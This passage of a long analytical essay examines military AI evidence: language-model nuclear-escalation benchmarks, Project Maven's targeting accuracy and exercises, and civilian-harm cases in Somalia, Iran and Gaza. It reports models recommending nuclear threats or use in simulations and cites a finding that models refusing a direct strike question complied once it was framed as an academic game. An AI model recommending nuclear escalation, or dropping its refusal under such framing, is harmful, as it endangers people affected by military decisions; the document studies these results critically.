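A game with many turns is difficult to repeat exactly, and each pair of models in the tournament met only six times. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked single questions, which they could repeat. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that also develops military decision systems for the US government.

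Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, or building nuclear weapons. The researchers inserted different countries and extra sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

In one escalation scenario, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Across all the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers, and nearly all of these choices were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose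 it in 29,580 answers.

It is impossible to say whether 8% or 23% is high. A program that picked at random would choose a nuclear option 40% of the time, since two of the five options are nuclear, and no human experts have answered the same questions. Differences between versions of the same question are more informative.

The country being advised made the largest difference. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was just under 10% when the model advised the United States and 31% when it advised North Korea. GLM's share rose from 13% to 55%. Some of this difference could be good advice, because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The difference could also come from the way English-language text usually describes North Korea. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't determine the cause, and they avoid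 calling the differences bias.

Framing mattered less, as shown by a version in which the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was under discussion. This significantly raised the nuclear share for three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. A threat to survival is a good reason to reconsider, and a much better one than the news that some officials favour a strike, but the researchers always added the two together, so their effects can't be separated.

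#### How bad 43% agreement is

All five of a model's answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would produce five matching answers on only about 44% of them. The researchers also shuffled the options each time, so the runs weren't exact repeats, although the order had little effect overall.

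More troubling, on 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has a 20% chance of getting that recommendation, and either way won't see that the model's answers vary.

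### Why the answers vary, and what repetition can fix

The software normally chooses each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. As with temperature scaling in image networks, a lower temperature makes the most likely word even more likely, and at 0 the software always chooses it. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Each word affects the ones after it, so a different choice early on can lead to a different plan.

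Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found that an army can't solve the problem of inconsistency by setting the temperature to 0, even though a model then gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. They gave five models a version of the Taiwan Strait crisis and had them write recommendations in their own words. A program then compared the recommendations by matching words with similar meanings, scoring identical texts 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In trials on other texts, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average and changing the meaning scored 0.37, so the researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as real differences.

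At a temperature of 1, repeated answers from all five models differed in meaning by this standard. The researchers then set the temperature to 0 and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, this could change the answers more than random sampling at a temperature of 1 had. Two officers who ask the same question in different words may therefore get different plans even at a temperature of 0. Each would get the same plan again by repeating the prompt, and neither could tell that the choice was close.

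The score is a rough measure of disagreement about decisions. Two plans can use different words for much the same orders, and replacing "hold fire" with "open fire" in a long plan would probably barely raise the score. The multiple-choice answers in the newer benchmark don't have this weakness, and they also varied.

Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put nine models in an invented crisis in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to the summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A difference in language doesn't justify different advice, as a difference in national doctrine might.

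Staff can check how stable a model's advice is by asking the same question many times, in several wordings, and reporting the spread of answers. If seven out of ten answers favour a threat, the commander learns that the advice is unstable, but this doesn't mean a threat has a 70% chance of being the best choice. Engineers can calibrate a vehicle detector because they know which pictures showed tanks, but nobody can count the right answers in a crisis, so the 70% only measures how often the model recommended a threat.

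Agreement between runs doesn't show that the advice is good. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. A language model can still be useful for listing options that staff then examine, since a missing or absurd option does less harm at that stage. Using it to choose between the options would require evidence that none of these studies can provide.

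### How much the objections matter

#### Invented games and fixed menus

The artificial set-ups are a good reason to ignore the absolute rates of nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The newer version may be more cautious, but Payne's game and the benchmark's questionnaire differ so much that the set-up probably explains much of the gap. Payne's label of "hawk" for Claude may therefore apply only to its behaviour in that game.

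Some researchers have tried to make the settings more realistic. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the game by Rivera and colleagues to possible future conflicts and a more modern set of actions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tests models in simulations drawn from teaching and professional training.

Fixed menus also distort some answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the others. In those cases they mostly proposed mixed or conditional responses, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. But the free-text recommendations varied as well, so the instability is not a product of the menus.

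Calling the task a game can remove refusals. Touchent notes that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model used in a headquarters might therefore refuse to launch even if it launched in a game. But refusals are unreliable protection. In the benchmark, where the prompt simply told the models that they were advisers on nuclear decisions, they refused six times in about 380,000 responses.

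#### Missing people and old models

The lack of human comparisons is a more serious gap. Only the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compares models with experts playing the same game, and that game had no nuclear options. Officials also disagree with one another, and the same official might give different advice on a different day. Nobody has measured how much officials' advice varies on the same scenarios, so the studies don't show that language models are less consistent than the people they would advise. They do count against the common sales argument that a machine will be steadier than a person in a crisis.

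Developers have replaced all the models from 2024, and the newer ones in the tournament and the benchmark already have successors, so individual percentages go out of date quickly. But unstable answers appeared in both the 2024 models and the 2026 benchmark.

#### Prompts unlike those in a headquarters

A system in real use would give the model maps, intelligence reports and doctrine, and a person would read its answer before anyone acted on it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. None of these experiments tested what a commander does after reading a model's advice, so they can't show whether a person would catch a bad recommendation.

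Better information might make the models' answers more consistent, or a longer prompt might only add more details that could change them. Jensen and colleagues conclude that each configured system needs its own tests. If bad results in a simple test don't carry over to a headquarters, sellers of such a system can't rely on good results from that test either.

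## Military exercises and official trials

The Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, already uses language models alongside vehicle detectors. US forces have tried it in exercises since 2020, but outsiders know about these exercises mostly from interviews. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Kraus (2026) notes that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

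### From sensor feed to strike order

"Maven" can mean a Pentagon programme or a software platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme, which includes neural networks for target recognition, from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which displays the networks' output on a map alongside much other information. In 2024, US Central Command's version of the system drew on 179 data sources.

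| Step | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Drone video, radar and satellite pictures, signals and documents arrive in one place | Mostly ordinary software |
| Detect | Boxes appear around possible targets | Neural networks |
| Confirm | Someone accepts or rejects the label | A person |
| Match a weapon | The system ranks aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel | A recommendation algorithm |
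| Order and check | A user orders the strike and watches the result | A person, using ordinary software |
| Ask and summarise | Staff put questions about documents and detections in plain English | A language model |

Project Maven planned to use neural networks from the start, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The networks give each possible detection a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity. Yellow boxes mark possible targets. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, deeplearning.ai's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that soldiers must not strike. Outlining a known hospital requires only its coordinates, so this protection is probably as good as the list of protected sites. A new clinic may have no outline, however good the networks are.

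A program can also match a weapon to a target without a neural network. An aircraft 150 kilometres away that flies at 900 kilometres an hour needs ten minutes to arrive. The program can work out this time for each aircraft by dividing distance by speed, then compare the results. CSIS doesn't specify which kind of algorithm Maven uses for this. If Maven uses a calculation like this one, an officer can check every step of the ranking, but can't check in the same way why the network put a box around the target.

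In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the language models speed up the steps around the decision. They don't find targets in pictures. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told her that they can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. But if a model receives only the labels, it can't identify a "vehicle" that is really a rock, and a pattern built on false detections may look as convincing as a real one.

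An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from the image networks. GZERO Media (2026) reports this as a rise in the number of targets the system can "process" each day, from about 1,000 to 5,000, while *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, says the United States can "identify and hit" 5,000. These claims are very different, since staff may process a target by rejecting it. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were correct.

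### The live-fire test of 2020

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice, became the main tester. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg report on its first live-fire test, at the North Carolina base now called Fort Bragg. A program scanned satellite pictures for possible targets, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a lorry-mounted rocket launcher, which fired at the tank.

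C4ISRNET describes the target in the first exercise as an inflatable tank standing in the open. If that is right, the network labelled a decoy as a tank and the soldiers confirmed it. This counts as a success in an exercise, because the inflatable was the intended target, but in a war it would waste a rocket. A single target in the open is almost no evidence of how often the network was right. The test showed that a target detected in a satellite picture could be passed to a launcher, with a person approving it in between.

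The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that passing target data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute. Most of that improvement must come from better connections between computers, because even a slow neural network doesn't take hours to process an image.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The corps then held a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines them. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles so that soldiers could try each new version and report problems.

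Probasco's best-known finding is that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. Probasco writes that many people consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in American military history.

The comparison comes from a study of how the corps developed the software. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one preparatory exercise. The passage with the claim doesn't define "performance" or give a figure for either cell. *Building the Tech Coalition*, CSET's summary of the study, describes what the corps matched as "artillery firing efficiency", which suggests a measure of speed or volume. CSIS repeats the claim as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity,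 but it quotes Probasco's passage word for word, so it isn't a second measurement.

Several things could make the gap look larger than it is. The 2003 cell was fighting a war against an enemy who moved and hid, with civilians nearby, whereas the corps fired at practice targets. Computer networks and satellite communications had also improved for two decades, which would have made many of the jobs unnecessary even without AI. The headcounts may not cover the same work. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, Probasco saw several of their engineers sitting beside the soldiers during exercises, and people elsewhere labelled the training pictures. The figure of 20 excludes all these people, though the figure of 2,000 may exclude similar helpers in 2003.

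Even a fair comparison would measure the whole platform rather than the neural networks alone. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, software that put all the data on one screen would cut a 100-hour job to 3 hours, while a neural network that did all the analysis would cut it only to 97. Cukor was speaking from memory and has a stake in the programme, but if his percentages are even roughly right, ordinary data software could account for most of the saving.

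A senior targeting officer gave Bloomberg a more modest estimate, saying he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is less than three times as many, and it cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. He was estimating his own speed, but the figures at least compare the same person doing the same job. Probasco reports that Army leaders had a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing else, each would have to make a decision at least every 72 seconds.

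CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". There is some evidence for the speed, but the exercise results that CSIS quotes don't include a count of wrong decisions. Kraus repeats Manson's account of an officer who agreed with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Accepting Maven's boxes this quickly is sensible if nearly all of them are right but dangerous if many are wrong. Maven also draws its boxes before the analyst has formed a view, and Ziadeh and Knoche found that this order makes people rely more on a machine.

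### How often the boxes are right

The first public accuracy figures date from December 2017, when Maven's networks began to label people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. Defense One (2017) reported that the networks were right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. Engineers sent several software updates in that time, so the networks did not improve on their own. The updates may have fitted the networks to the streets and light of one area.

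Kraus, citing Manson's book, writes that other early users, special forces in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them at times, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. This error rate and the 80% figure could both be true, because a network can label most of the real cars correctly even if most of the boxes it draws are false, as in the hypothetical road detector example.

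*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises test figures that Bloomberg had by early 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while the corps's analysts did so 84% of the time. The summary adds that Maven's training images came largely from deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere. Probasco confirms that performance also dropped when the weather changed, but gives no figure.

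On these figures the analysts were clearly better at recognising the objects they looked at, but they can't look at everything. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over a day's satellite pictures and analysts have time to study a tenth of the pictures. They would find 84 tanks. A network that scanned every picture would flag 600. If analysts then confirmed 84% of those, their usual rate, they would find 504. This assumes that "identified correctly" means the share of real objects found and that the analysts have time to check all the flags.

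The second assumption may be wrong. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. A search of an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 false detections. At ten seconds each, an analyst would need about 11 hours to reject them all. A higher confidence threshold would reduce false detections but increase missed tanks, and the published summaries don't give both figures from the same test.

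*Point, click, destroy* also reports, citing Manson's book, that models with success rates of 70% in Afghanistan fell to 30% against the jungle background of the Philippines. These results apply to particular models in particular places, and the engineers have since replaced many models. CSIS writes that Maven's performance "has improved dramatically" since 2024, but supports this with the spread of its features across the armed forces and gives no newer accuracy figure. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to Maven today, and outsiders have no official number to replace it.

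Speed of detection is easier to show. In one case in Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected him in less than a second. The network could be very useful here as a second check alongside the analyst. But people remembered this video because of the shepherd, and a fair test would also include hours of video with nobody in it, to count how often Maven falsely detected a person.

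Probasco found that soldiers in the exercises switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy, and that developers then improved performance in different weather. This is a good argument for frequent exercises. But soldiers notice false alarms more easily than missed targets, because they can see a box around a bush but have no reason to notice a tank without one. Catching missed targets requires knowing where every tank is, which is easy on a training range and nearly impossible in a war.

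### Networks that fly

In air combat, a network has to choose movements instead of labels. DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, pitted programs from eight teams against one another in simulated F-16s. Heron Systems, a small company, trained the winning program with reinforcement learning. The program then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none.

The simulation favored the program, which received exact information about the other aircraft's position while the pilot had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The fights involved only guns. Heron's program was good at firing while the two aircraft flew almost head-on at each other, a tactic that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. A program that loses nothing by crashing can learn to take that risk, but the pilot had spent his career learning to avoid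 it. The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce very precise flying when the program has exact information about the fight, but not that the program could have found its opponent on its own.

DARPA next moved such programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. The programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to nose-to-nose attacks. According to DARPA's announcement of April 2024, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Pilots on board the X-62A could switch the program off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

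DARPA didn't say who had won. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that, according to the people running the tests, some versions were already beating human pilots, but it gave no table of results. It also described a flight in which the program manoeuvred the aircraft with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat. He said afterwards that he would trust it to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight may have been good evidence of how smoothly the program flew, but it didn't test whether the program could tell which aircraft it should shoot at.

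The number of flights was also small for a safety claim. DARPA counted 21 test flights up to the first dogfights. Even if the pilots had never needed to take over, the true rate of necessary takeovers could have been as high as one flight in seven, by the same rule that limits what a perfect benchmark score can prove. Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of software during those flights, so they didn't all test the same program. The safety arrangements allow for this uncertainty, because a pilot who sees the aircraft heading for a collision can take control without knowing why the network chose that turn, provided there is enough time to react.

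A Swedish trial tested air combat at longer range. Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, and the German company Helsing announced in June 2025 that Helsing's program Centaur had flown a Gripen E on three flights, the last against another real Gripen. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. At that range, an aircraft depends on its sensors to locate its opponent, so the task is closer to real air combat than a gun fight with perfect information is. The two companies were reporting on their own product and didn't publish a score that others could check.

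Manson told Bateman that target recognition "has not been successful" on two American drone projects, the aerial Goalkeeper and Whiplash, an armed jet ski. Engineers adapted Maven's networks with pictures of Chinese ships, and the networks sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. But the software arrived late and was hard to fit to different drones, and companies that preferred their own resisted it. In another trial she describes, an autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, overturned the boat towing it and headed for the captain in the water. The organisers stopped the test and wrote new safety procedures. Nothing in her account suggests that a network misidentified anything, and a more accurate one wouldn't have kept the boat from entering the wrong mode.

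### What auditors and testers have published

Official audits have looked more closely at how the Pentagon manages these systems than at how often they are right. In 2022 its inspector general found that the Maven team had "successfully monitored and managed" its contracts, Probasco reports, and mainly asked the team to document its methods better so that others could learn from them. That finding is reassuring about the contracts, but an auditor can reach it without checking whether the system identified objects correctly.

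The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the wider plan to connect all the services' sensors and weapons, of which Maven is now a core part. According to CSIS's summary of the GAO's April 2025 report, the Pentagon had no framework to guide the plan and hadn't set concrete goals for tracking progress. The auditors also found duplicated work and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". If one corps finds that a detector fails in fog, another may therefore have to find this out for itself.

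Maven does have testers, including the MORSE Corporation, which Probasco says the programme hired to evaluate software continuously during development. Such testing can be thorough, and its results reach the developers within weeks. However, it serves the programme that pays for it, and General Michael Kurilla, who championed the exercises, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. A team judged this way has more reason to work on speed than to publish its false alarms.

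Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to provide more independent oversight of realistic tests of major weapons. The office reports to Congress and the defence secretary. The Pentagon published a manual on such tests for AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

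The services still run their own tests despite the staff cut, but neural networks need more testing than most equipment. A detector may change every 90 days, and the old version's score no longer describes the one in use, whereas a tank gun that passes its trials will behave much the same next year. With half the staff, the office can either examine fewer systems or rely more on the programmes' own results.

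## Records from combat

Armed forces at war often announce how many targets they hit, but they seldom disclose how many of those targets were wrong, and almost never which strikes began with a neural network's detection. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of American strikes aided by Project Maven's algorithms is still classified. Shabibi wrote the piece for Airwars, which collects reports of civilian harm.

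Even the number of civilians killed is disputed. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reports that Airwars had counted 71 to 139 civilians killed by American forces in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command had admitted to two.

### The van at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

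This account comes from *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the Airwars investigation. The information about Maven's role comes from Katrina Manson's book, and the men's story comes from an interview Barakat gave to the American broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The military opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

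If the account is right, there was a vehicle on the road, and the network's detection would count as correct on a benchmark. But the label "vehicle" doesn't identify the people inside, and somebody still had to decide that they were hostile. Better detection gives a commander more of these decisions to make. The detection at Barisha apparently led to a strike, while an earlier detection might have stopped a strike in the drone video with the shepherd.

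Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It isn't public what the commander saw on the screen, or whether the helicopter crews looked at the van themselves before firing.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars compared the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, and the table adds the deaths per strike.

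| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the rise in strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

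The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. The fractions in the table work out to roughly 9 of 64 strikes harming civilians before Maven and 31 or 32 of 153 afterwards. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed. Deaths per strike vary even more, because a single strike on a crowded house can move the average.

#### Looser rules

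At nearly the same time, in March 2017, President Trump changed the rules for American strikes by designating parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Bot Mutiny adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that private contractors played a larger part.

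Looser rules could lead to more strikes and more harm per strike. Amnesty International concluded that the looser rules had led to mistakes and misidentification, according to another article in The Intercept (2019), though Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a later investigation of 884 air operations in those countries also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept.

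A better test would look separately at the roughly nine months before Maven arrived when American forces already had the looser rules but not the software. If strikes became deadlier during those months, the rules are the more likely cause. If they became deadlier only after December, Maven is a more likely cause, as is anything else that changed that winter. The totals for the two years before Maven combine those nine months with the 15 before them, so they can't show when strikes became deadlier.

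#### Who was president

The number of strikes in Somalia has varied much more with the president than with the software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. (Airwars's figures differ because they include alleged strikes.) Under Biden, the Army was using Maven in exercises and improving it, yet strikes fell by three-quarters. Maven may make a high rate of strikes easier to sustain, but it evidently doesn't determine the rate.

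It's also unclear how much the software did in Somalia, because special forces there disconnected it at first. Bot Mutiny repeats figures from Manson's book showing that the first generation of models had detection rates below 30% in new and uncertain terrain, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

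#### How solid the death counts are

Airwars grades its reports by the strength of the evidence. Its *US Forces in Somalia* counts at least 91 deaths for the whole campaign, including only those that US forces confirmed or at least two credible sources reported. The minimums in the before-and-after comparison add up to 104 for four years alone, so the comparison probably includes weaker reports, such as those with a single source. If relatives and journalists became more likely to report deaths after 2017, increased reporting would account for part of the rise. However, Airwars probably misses some deaths in remote areas.

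The comparison therefore can't show that Maven led to more civilian deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it does. The narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm holds up, and it counts against advocates who present greater precision as an established benefit. Asked about the findings, Palantir offered only an assurance, calling its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

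### The war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or at least one every 86 seconds.

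These rates are impressive, but they depend on how many missiles and aircraft were ready and how much of the target list the staff had already prepared. They also don't account for mistakes. Even at 99% accuracy, 130 of the 13,000 targets would have been wrong.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, goes further and states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. For that total, it links to a Reuters article of 20 March, when the 38-day campaign had more than two weeks left, so the number must have come from somewhere else. "Supported" is also vague, since it could mean that a neural network found the target or that an officer looked up its coordinates on Maven's map.

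Maven spread during the war. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, told the conference where Stanley also spoke that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. These figures don't show how many users choose targets or how often the software is right.

The role of language models is even harder to establish. According to press reports, Claude was part of Maven during the war, but the published totals of targets and users don't separate what a language model contributed from what image networks or ordinary data software did.

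#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described its findings to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity, and Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carries the story. In their account, the mistake passed through several stages:

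1. Years earlier, American intelligence had identified the site as part of a military compound. By 2017 builders had walled the school off from the base, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.
2. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
3. The old classification went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.
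4. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't say why they expected this.
5. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one.

The wrong label was already in the database, so this could have happened without a network misreading an image, and a more accurate tank detector wouldn't have corrected it. The failure the officials connect with AI is that people relied on the software for a check it wasn't making. This is an error of omission, which the West Point experiment couldn't test. A list of what Maven does and doesn't check might have helped more than any explanation of a network's output.

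Speed probably contributed too. Staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. A slower team might have made the same mistake, since it would have started from the same outdated entry, but it would have had more time to check a recent satellite picture. The officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming first assault, which was unrelated to software and left less time to finalise targets.

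Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That fits the officials' account if "fault" means failing to do something the software was supposed to do. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many anomalies they miss, or how often they flag a target when the intelligence behind it is consistent.

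There is no full official account of the strike. The administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes. The mission's report isn't binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body that received the report. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold the Pentagon's own findings until after the elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

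### Lavender and the Gospel

The most specific public claims about a targeting program's error rate come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said the army approved the program for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

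The Israeli army denies the central claim. It told The Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts have to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database can also hold a score. They conflict on how officers used the system, and outsiders have no records to settle this. The 20-second figure comes from one man's description of his own work, so other units may have taken longer.

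If the officers are right about the 10%, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would be wrongly listed. Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so that is roughly one non-militant in 600, which would look like an excellent false-alarm rate on a benchmark. The list of innocent people would still be long, as with the hypothetical road detector. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex would catch an error only if the person listed was a woman.

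The 90% figure also applies to only one threshold and one definition of "militant". Abraham's sources said the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. Lowering it normally produces more mistakes. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers. A program trained to treat them as militants would mark more people like them, and a checker using the same loose definition would count those marks as correct.

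A separate program, the Gospel, recommends buildings rather than people as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, more than 700 times the previous rate of about 50 a year. His figures, like the American totals, do not include a count of errors.

It isn't public whether either program is a neural network. Human Rights Watch, in a 2024 briefing on Israel's digital tools in Gaza, linked Lavender to positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers supply a list of known members of a group and a large population without labels, and the program looks for people who resemble the members. Engineers can build such a program with a neural network, decision trees or simpler statistical formulas. If the allegations are true, they are strong evidence about loose labels and hurried review, but weak evidence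 about neural networks in particular.

### Drones that finish the flight alone

In Ukraine the network's task is much narrower. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, which jamming can cut. The link is most likely to fail near the target, where the drone also flies low and the ground can block the signal. At 25 metres a second, the last 400 metres take 16 seconds. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still good. A small computer on the drone then finds the marked object in each new frame and steers to keep it centred, without the radio link.

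Kateryna Bondar wrote in a March 2025 study for CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would cut the average number of drones needed for each hit from about seven to between one and two. But in October 2024, an official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, with new pilots as low as 10%. He predicted a rate of about 80% with AI. Compared with experienced crews, the gain is roughly twofold, rather than the fivefold gain in Bondar's figures.

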